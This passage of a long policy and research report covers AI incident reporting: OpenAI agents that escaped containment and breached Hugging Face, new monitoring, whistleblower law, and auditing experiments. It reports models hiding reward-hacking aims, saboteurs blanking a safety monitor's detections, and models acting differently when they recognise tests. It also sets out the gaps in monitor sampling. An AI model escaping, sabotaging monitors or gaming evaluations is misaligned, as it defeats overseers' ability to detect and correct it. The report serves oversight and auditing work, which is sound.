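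OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. On the forum LessWrong, where the report was posted as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a commenter called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral investigator with the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. METR worried that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and said this had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions.

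Mowshowitz (2026), the commentator who writes as thezvi, objects in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's own report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The report records that on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, for instance, but not what they thought was happening.

An inquiry could recover some of this by interviewing the responders about that day, as in the critical decision method. It should first collect the messages they wrote at the time, because people who know how an event ended tend to remember having seen it coming. Before showing each person anyone else's timeline, it should ask what they had noticed. The team that saw the board in May would be worth interviewing first, since its members could say whether they reported it, and to whom.

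Staff may be less willing to answer next time. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had broken clear rules on confidential information. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, a Russian report citing the Associated Press, gives Korbak's account that OpenAI attributed his dismissal to how he had communicated with METR. He said that such contact was part of his job and that nobody had given him details. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety or to employees speaking openly. Even if OpenAI is right, its staff now have reason to wonder what they can safely tell an investigator. A developer that wants candid answers needs to settle this in writing before interviews begin.

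### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now has a rule for alerts like the one of 27 June. Its most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the responders let the test run because they saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would have needed evidence that it was safe to continue.

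The company is also writing a procedure that sets out which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may stop a test. It is meant to cover problems that employees notice as well as automated alerts, so it should apply when a team sees something odd in a transcript, as one did in May.

OpenAI has extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning training and all tests of its frontier models. When it replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, the system raised an alert at the point in the records about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a check of this result.

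The replay may also have started timing the incident late. OpenAI's August report dated the agents' first internet contact after the restart to just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers. An alert some 30 hours before the breach would have come nearly two days after that contact.

A real case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But OpenAI's account would not include incidents that the monitors missed, so we can infer little from one success about how often they work.

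The system's first layer looks for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI doesn't yet know how well this layer recognises unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so the system also sends the next reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the layer did not flag. If the system samples each agent's work separately and the first layer misses everything, misbehaviour by 59 agents would have a 95% chance of reaching that reviewer at least once. An attack by hundreds of agents, like the one on Hugging Face, would almost certainly reach the reviewer, but a single agent's visit to a site like Medicare's would have only a 5% chance of doing so.

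## Reporting channels and the law on reporting a suspicion

An employee who notices something that automated monitors miss has to decide whether to tell anyone. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and anyone who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, told a Senate hearing that people also had to hide that they had signed. His testimony appears in San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

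Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, refused to sign the agreement and risked losing nearly $2 million. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Former employees are a useful source for outsiders because they have worked with unreleased models and no longer depend on the company for a salary or promotion, but the agreement gave them a financial reason to stay silent.

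In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not help, because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not illegal.

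Suppose an engineer suspects that a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. If releasing such a model is legal, a law that protects only people who report illegal acts would not protect her, however strong her evidence.

The letter asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked them to support open criticism and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

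### What California's law protects

California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, partly closes the gap the letter described. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties. In January, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. That list is probably out of date.

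SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has broken the law's rules on transparency, such as the duty to report serious incidents.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

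Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate. The law does not cover reports to journalists, the public or outside evaluators, so it would not have protected Kokotajlo for warning the public.

A developer may not use a contract to prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. That would rule out an agreement forbidding her to contact the Attorney General. San Francisco Public Press points out that the law does not mention taking back an employee's shares, but a court might treat a threat to take them back as preventing disclosure.

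### A belief, with reasons but without proof

To have reasonable cause, an employee needs grounds that would persuade a sensible person in her position, but she does not have to be right. This standard lets her report a suspicion without proof, which matters because the proof is usually in records she can't search. For example, she may have seen one odd transcript, while the company holds many others that would show whether it was a fluke.

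SB 53 gives an employee who reports a suspicion the same protection whether or not an investigation confirms it, provided that her grounds were reasonable and the law covers the danger she suspected. If the law protected only people who turned out to be right, an employee who thought there was a 20% chance that what she saw was serious would face an 80% chance of having no protection, and would have good reason to say nothing.

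An employee also doesn't have to believe that a disaster will happen, only that there is a danger of one. An engineer might put the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon at 2% and still reasonably believe that the risk is material. But the law doesn't say how likely a risk must be to count. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting, because the harm from a new kind of risk is so hard to estimate. An employee may have good reason to think a model is evading its monitors but not know whether 5 or 500 people could be hurt.

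To qualify for protection under SB 53, an employee needs reasonable grounds for her report, not proof. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy overstated the difficulty when she told San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need a crystal ball to qualify. The law also protects reports of a danger before any harm occurs, although the newspaper lists it as giving no such protection. The newspaper seems to have relied on the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of the four types of incident in that definition involve actual harm, but the definition helps determine which employees are covered and does not limit what they can report.

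The law requires less of an employee who uses the company's internal anonymous channel. She needs only to believe in good faith that there is a danger, meaning honestly, with or without good grounds. LawAI points out that if she lacks reasonable cause, and the company finds out who she is and punishes her for reporting, she has no claim under SB 53's ban on retaliation.

This gap matters most for people with tacit knowledge. A tester who is sure a model has become more deceptive, but can't say why, may be right and still struggle to show reasonable cause. She would be safer if someone first helped her recall the particular conversations behind her impression, as an interviewer does in the critical decision method, so that she could report what the model did as well as how it seemed to her.

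### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) if the theft causes loss or injury, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and materially increases catastrophic risk.

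LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety. A broad reading could include anyone in information security, since they help prevent theft of the model weights, while a narrow one might cover only the part of a safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. A court may have to settle the question, but an employee would have to judge whether they are covered before it rules.

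Even the broad reading would probably leave out a programmer who uses an unreleased model all day to build products. She may know more about how it behaves on long tasks than anyone on the safety team. A colleague who is covered could report what she told them, but the evidence would be second-hand, and a warning can weaken as it is passed on, as the engineers' warning did when managers relayed it before the Challenger launch.

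The definition also excludes contractors and staff at outside testing organisations. Developers often use contractors to attack a model to find its flaws, so SB 53 doesn't protect some of the people paid to find dangers when they report one. Earlier drafts of the bill covered all employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. According to San Francisco Public Press, amendments in early September 2025 removed protection for most of these people, a few weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill.

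Employees outside the definition still have some protection. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, and Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a copy of the statute, confirms that this includes violations of SB 53. SB 53 widened this protection by making several things illegal that previously were not. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks.

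Suppose a programmer answered a staff survey about a model's ability to help with weapons, and believes the company's published summary misrepresents the answers. She can report this to the Attorney General as a suspected false statement, even though assessing weapons risk is not her job. The law excuses statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it would probably excuse an honest counting error, like the missing answer that Anthropic counted as a no in its survey on Opus 4.6.

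### What happens after someone reports

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

The monthly update lets an employee correct a misunderstanding. If the company reports that it found no sign of a problem in the logs from June, she can reply that she saw the problem in May. She can also learn from the update whether anyone is taking her report seriously, which may affect whether she goes to the Attorney General.

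Suppose a covered employee reports a danger and loses her job three weeks later. To win a retaliation case, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay her legal fees if she wins.

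Shifting the burden of proof helps because an employee can rarely prove why her employer dismissed her. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues report that she had also raised child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her concerns had nothing to do with it. She denies the discrimination. SB 53 would probably not help in a case like hers, since concerns about children using a product are unlikely to meet its definition of a catastrophic risk.

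LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules, and doubts that it would deter a company with revenue above $500 million. It expects employee lawsuits to be the stronger deterrent, because employees can win damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* gives a less confident assessment and predicts more litigation over what employees can recover.

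A report to the state may also result in no action. The Attorney General can pass it to other authorities, but LawAI finds no clear mandate for the office to intervene if the company has broken no law. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, lacks clear powers to make companies change anything. So the law protects people who report dangers that break no law, as the Right to Warn letter called for, but makes no one responsible for dealing with those dangers.

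### Europe, New York and Congress

The European Commission's AI Office launched an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act, and they can stay anonymous even when answering follow-up questions. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report such breaches. The directive expressly covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have not yet happened but very probably will.

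Unlike SB 53, the European rules protect only reports of breaches. This limit, which the Right to Warn letter criticized in ordinary whistleblower protections, matters less in practice because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee who thinks her company is ignoring such a risk can report that as a suspected breach.

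| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's general law | All employees | Violations of the law |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Dangers from catastrophic risks, and violations of SB 53 |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| EU directive | Current and former staff, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of the AI Act and other EU laws |
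| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law on AI, and failures to respond to specific dangers |

All five use some version of a reasonable-belief standard, but they differ much more in whom they protect. New York's general law also has no 50-casualty threshold. LawAI notes that the law can cover a risk of significant harm to one person, so an AI company's contractor in New York may have better protection than an employee in California.

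Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and it went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, lists 22 groups backing the bill, including the National Whistleblower Center. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

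Another federal proposal could override the state laws. A House draft from June 2026 combined whistleblower protections and independent safety audits with a three-year block on state laws about developing models, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Its sponsors later split it into separate bills. The one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to a sponsor's office cited in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If it also replaced SB 53's whistleblower clauses, staff in California would depend on whatever protections Congress put in their place.

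### The companies' own policies

A company's policy can cover more people and more kinds of concern than the law does. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, scored nine companies' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items. The institute used evidence up to 3 June from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. It gave a zero where it had no information, so a zero can mean that a company lacks an item or has not disclosed it.

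| Provision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good faith or reasonable cause is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Anonymous reporting with two-way contact | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidentiality agreements can't block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reports to outside AI safety bodies | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback to the reporter within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
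| Right to appeal against the outcome | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Training for staff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Average over all 29 points | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Alibaba Cloud and Mistral averaged 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored nothing.

On paper, then, all five companies in the table protect someone who honestly reports a mistaken suspicion. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) asked whether a company protects people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, instead of requiring certainty.

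Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic said only that it expected to share more soon. By early 2026 it had published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how to report a breach, how the company investigates, and its promises of confidentiality and no retaliation. However, Anthropic scored zero for having a separate channel for complaints about executives and zero for protecting people who go to the media as a last resort. A separate channel could matter a great deal at a company where one officer makes the final decision about risk.

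OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, dated January 2026, includes an outside reporting line. It did best on deadlines, scoring full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days and for giving feedback within three months. Google has no public policy and earned most of its score from its answers to the institute. Outsiders can't check such answers against the policy itself, and employees can't easily hold a company to a promise it made in a questionnaire.

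Meta told the institute that it was developing a procedure for reports about catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. Employees would be able to report anonymously, and their reports would go to Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. Meta also obtained a ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. An employee deciding whether to speak may pay more attention to that case than to the policy, even though her book isn't about a dangerous AI model.

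Most of the disputes in the institute's record concern harassment, military contracts or products rather than suspicions about a model. They suggest how a company treats critics in general, but not how it would handle an engineer who reports that a model seems to detect when it is being tested.

### Do staff know about the channels, and trust them?

A good policy won't help if staff have never heard of it or don't believe it. The institute looked for measures of whether the channels work, such as how many reports arrive, how many are anonymous, how quickly the company investigates and how satisfied the people who reported are. All nine companies scored zero on this. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly statistics on whistleblowing, so large companies can do this.

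The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, encourages this kind of measurement. Its Measure 8.3 gives examples of a healthy risk culture, which according to the Future of Life Institute include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and making it easy to find. The examples also include anonymous surveys showing that staff know the channels and feel comfortable raising concerns, and signs that people use the channels and the company acts on their reports. These are only examples, so a company can sign the Code without running a survey.

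The institute's benchmark for good practice is an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. If 200 randomly chosen employees responded and 70% agreed, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. A company should also report the result by team, because an average of 70% could hide a safety team in which only 30% agreed, and safety staff are the most likely to have something to report.

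Without such a survey, the number of reports is hard to interpret. Suppose ten employees have a serious concern during a year. If each has a 40% chance of reporting it, the company will almost certainly hear from at least one. If they distrust the channel and each has only a 5% chance, the company has a 60% chance of hearing nothing, and its directors may conclude that nobody has a serious concern.

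From 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about reports from covered employees. It will not include concerns that stayed inside a company.

### Outsiders who ask the questions

A reporting channel works only if an employee realises that she has seen something important and decides to act. An outsider can learn what she saw by asking her, even if she has done neither. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's plan for embedded outside evaluators. Such an evaluator could ask a programmer what has surprised her lately and connect her answer to earlier signs of the same problem.

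Routine interviews also protect the people who report concerns. If an evaluator talks only to one person who volunteered and then raises a problem with management, everyone can guess who told her. If she has talked to 30 people that month, it could have been any of them.

Random interviews alone would often miss what only a few employees know. Suppose five of a company's 300 researchers have noticed a problem. An evaluator who interviews 30 researchers at random has about a 41% chance of reaching at least one of the five. She can improve her chances by asking each person who else has seen something odd, and by choosing people who worked on the tests that went wrong. She therefore needs the right to choose whom she interviews and to talk to them without a manager present.

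Employees also need protection when they talk to outside evaluators, and SB 53 doesn't provide it, because outside evaluators are not on its list of recipients. In a dispute at OpenAI this autumn, a dismissed safety researcher said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI also scored zero for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies. A developer could provide this protection by stating in employment contracts that staff may answer an embedded evaluator's questions, and that their confidentiality agreements don't apply to those answers.

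The September promises are voluntary, so a company could withdraw them when an evaluator becomes inconvenient. Audits required by law would be harder to avoid. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, provides for independent audits, and the Future of Life Institute lists clauses in it on retaliation and anonymous reporting that match those in SB 53. An auditor can confirm from documents that a company has a reporting channel, but needs to interview staff to find out whether they would use it.

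The FRONTIER Act would require review by independent organisations nationwide. In mid-September it was still in committee, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the original draft, hoped for a hearing in November.

### Trade secrets, false alarms and unanswered reports

Companies worry that wider protection would expose their secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had whistleblower protection, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers. He said his group had tried to balance the public's safety with the companies' concerns about secrets and publicity.

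The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, since a report about a model may have to describe how the company trained it. But it is a stronger argument for limiting who receives reports than for limiting who can make them. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and officials must consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. Federal law gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected legal violation. A contractor who reports to the Attorney General puts a company's secrets at no more risk than an employee who does the same.

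Embedded evaluators pose a greater risk because they would see much more, and some might work at several competing companies. Confidentiality agreements can deal with this risk if they let the company remove technical details, but not conclusions, from what an evaluator publishes.

Protecting people who report suspicions will also produce false alarms. Suppose a company receives 20 reports a year, two of which identify a real danger, and each takes six working days to investigate. The 18 false alarms take 108 working days, about half a year of one person's time. That is little time for a company with thousands of employees to spend on finding two real dangers. If it received 400 reports and only two identified a real danger, the false alarms would take nearly 2,400 days, and tired investigators might start to dismiss reports without looking into them. Reports are easier to sort quickly when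 people say what they saw, as a reasonable-cause standard encourages them to do.

The hardest problem is a company that receives a report and does nothing, as reportedly happened after two OpenAI employees emailed executives before the Hugging Face attack. SB 53's duty to inform directors applies to reports made through the anonymous channel, so an email to executives would not trigger it. An employee who fears her manager will ignore a warning may therefore do better to use the channel, even if she is happy to give her name.

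Directors can ignore a report too, and the law does not require them to answer it. Aviation's confidential system avoids part of this problem because reports go to NASA rather than to the airline. An AI company could come closer to that by letting an employee appeal to someone outside management when she thinks an investigation has missed the point. Of the nine companies, only Google scored any points for a right of appeal, and it got five out of ten.

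## Experiments on what builders can find out about their own model

Even with strong legal protection, employees can report only what they have noticed. If nobody on the staff has noticed a flaw, the developer has to find it by inspecting the model. Researchers measure how well inspection works by training a flaw into a model and asking people who don't know what the flaw is to find it.

### A model with a hidden aim

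In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. They also trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

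Four teams are too few to show how often such an audit succeeds. Three of the four succeeded, so the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The same teams cannot repeat the audit, because they now know the answer.

Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the same game in July 2025. Each agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which help people understand the numerical activity inside a model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and the researchers' system pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

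If the agents' attempts had been independent, and the system had always recognised a correct answer, four agents would have been enough to reach about 43%. The researchers presumably used more than four, so the agents must often have made the same mistakes, or the system must have missed some correct answers. A developer can run into both problems when it puts the same question to more of its staff.

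The game also suggests that insiders have an advantage because outsiders rarely have access to the interpretability tools and the search of the training data that were key to the agents' successes. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a game in which auditors who could only send prompts and read replies failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Anthropic has released an open replication of the model with the hidden aim, so outsiders can practise with full access, though not on Claude itself.

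But the human teams had another advantage that a developer's staff normally lack. They knew that there was something to find in the model and that they could stop once they had found it. In a real audit there may be nothing to find, and an auditor who finds one flaw doesn't know whether there is another. The experiment shows that people with a reason to search can succeed, but not that they would have started searching without one.

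### Fifty-six models with hidden habits

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of puzzles by training versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was inventing citations about AI safety, and another was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers trained two versions on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all 56 models not to confess, using a gentler and a harsher method.

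The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The auditor only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues plain text outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
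| Prefilling | The auditor supplies the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | The auditor reads summaries of conversations held by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The auditor alters the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote a wide range of prompts for the auditor. Without the helper, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the auditor never used it.

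These success rates are generous because a run counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right. A developer would have to check all ten, and an auditor told to make ten guesses about a model with no flaw would produce ten false leads.

Insiders may still have an advantage even though the best tools did not look inside the model, because outsiders often can't use these tools either. Anthropic says that external users generally can't supply the start of a reply for Opus 4.6 or any newer Claude model. The auditor limited to ordinary chat, as an outsider might be, succeeded 35.5% of the time. The AuditBench auditor also could not search the training data, which had helped so much in the earlier game.

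The auditor's success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the gentler training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the harsher training. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on that group. Nobody knows which group a model with a real hidden flaw would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that flaws planted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely.

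The auditor also failed to understand some of the evidence it found. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. An interpretability tool picked out internal features related to competitive programming, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. The auditor read summaries that described this directly, but it called the behavior sycophancy. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o's testers had made the opposite mistake and described sycophancy as a matter of tone.

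Steering a model towards honesty often made it produce false confessions of misbehaviour, which the auditor then investigated instead of continuing to explore.

### Saboteurs hidden by an average

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and prepared two harmless ones for comparison. When asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur stopped the crashes by making the monitor's detection functions return nothing.

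An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which would happen one time in 32 by random guessing. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, including statements of their intentions, and had almost always scored those transcripts correctly. But its overall report left this evidence out, and the two models' average scores looked much like those of the harmless models. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for bad behaviour instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.07. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading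 the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the auditor had rated as bizarre.

An average of staff ratings can hide one engineer's warning in the same way.

Treutlein and colleagues made the game unusually hard in one respect, because even their harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones. It was easy in other respects, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide and Bowman knew some of the models might be saboteurs. He still missed some evidence. When the researchers gave one model the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", it went on to describe a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

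### A flaw that researchers found by accident

Training can also produce flaws that nobody planned. Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and found that it began to behave badly in areas unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models, each narrowly trained on medical, financial or sports data. The researchers gave each model 168 prompts from outside its training subject and collected eight answers to each prompt. They classed 26.8% of the medical model's answers as misaligned, 34.5% of the financial model's and 27.3% of the sports model's.

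Training data doesn't have to be malicious to produce answers that count as misaligned. In an experiment for *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), researchers trained one model on aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, and the researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. Of the first model's 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) were misaligned, as were 47 of the second's 1,039 (4.5%). An earlier study found a rate of 4.0% after training on code designed to be harmful. Someone checking the training data for malicious examples would probably have approved both sets of preferences.

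The original discovery was accidental, so intuition had not led the discoverers to look for the effect. Other experts might still have predicted it if someone had asked them. A developer can measure its staff's foresight by describing a planned training run to them and recording their predictions before anyone sees the results. The developer should include plenty of runs that are likely to turn out normally, or staff will learn to predict a surprise every time.

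Researchers have also struggled to describe the effect since discovering it. In the experiments for *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately. The researchers later traced most of this apparent cure to differences in response length in the training data. After they evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned, cure them and make them misaligned again.

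*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A low overall rate could also hide a large change in one behaviour. An engineer who complains about one specific change in a model may therefore be right even if its overall rate has stayed the same.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

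Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes it unsafe to assume that a model would behave the same way if no one were inspecting it. People who inspect models usually make this assumption.

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Opus 5 would undermine safety research. The model mentioned that it might be being tested in 9.8% of runs in one set and 2.8% in another. These rates are low, partly because the institute had found ways to make its tests more realistic. But when the institute showed Opus 5 pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one an imitation, the model identified the real one 95% of the time. Opus 4.7 had scored 72%, and guessing would score 50%. The institute warned that it could not be confident that good behaviour in its tests represented behaviour in real use.

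A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests in Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse. thezvi points out that this reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but did little to stop it from recognising tests silently. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, also tested Opus 4.6 and saw so much evaluation awareness that it could not reach a formal assessment in the time it had.

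Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September, has much higher evaluation awareness than its predecessors. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz finds evidence both for and against the idea that this awareness affected its safety results. He quotes the model reasoning that it must not hijack a compiler, because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. The model held back, but this gives testers little idea what it would do if it didn't expect to appear in a paper.

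Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In November, OpenAI compared how well six of its models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, its programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's Spanish-language report *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

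The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect the warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred instead that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning itself for an attack. OpenAI's researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly, and that six models are a small sample.

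Staff face the same difficulty when they try a model out. If an employee invents a task to see what the model will do, the model may recognise it as a test. She can learn more by giving it real work, because OpenAI's models suspected a test much less often in real use, though they still sometimes did.

But even an employee's real work may look different from a customer's. Treutlein and colleagues trained models to sabotage work, and these models did far more damage to Anthropic's projects than to other people's. A model with the opposite tendency would behave well for its developer's staff and badly for everyone else. The staff could use it for a year without seeing anything wrong, and would sincerely but mistakenly think well of it.

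Sheshadri and colleagues built a mild example, a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated other people normally. An auditor using ordinary chat rarely noticed the difference. When the auditor had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A developer could look for such differences by having some staff do real work through ordinary customer accounts, with the company's name and internal tools removed.

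### Reading what the model leaves unsaid

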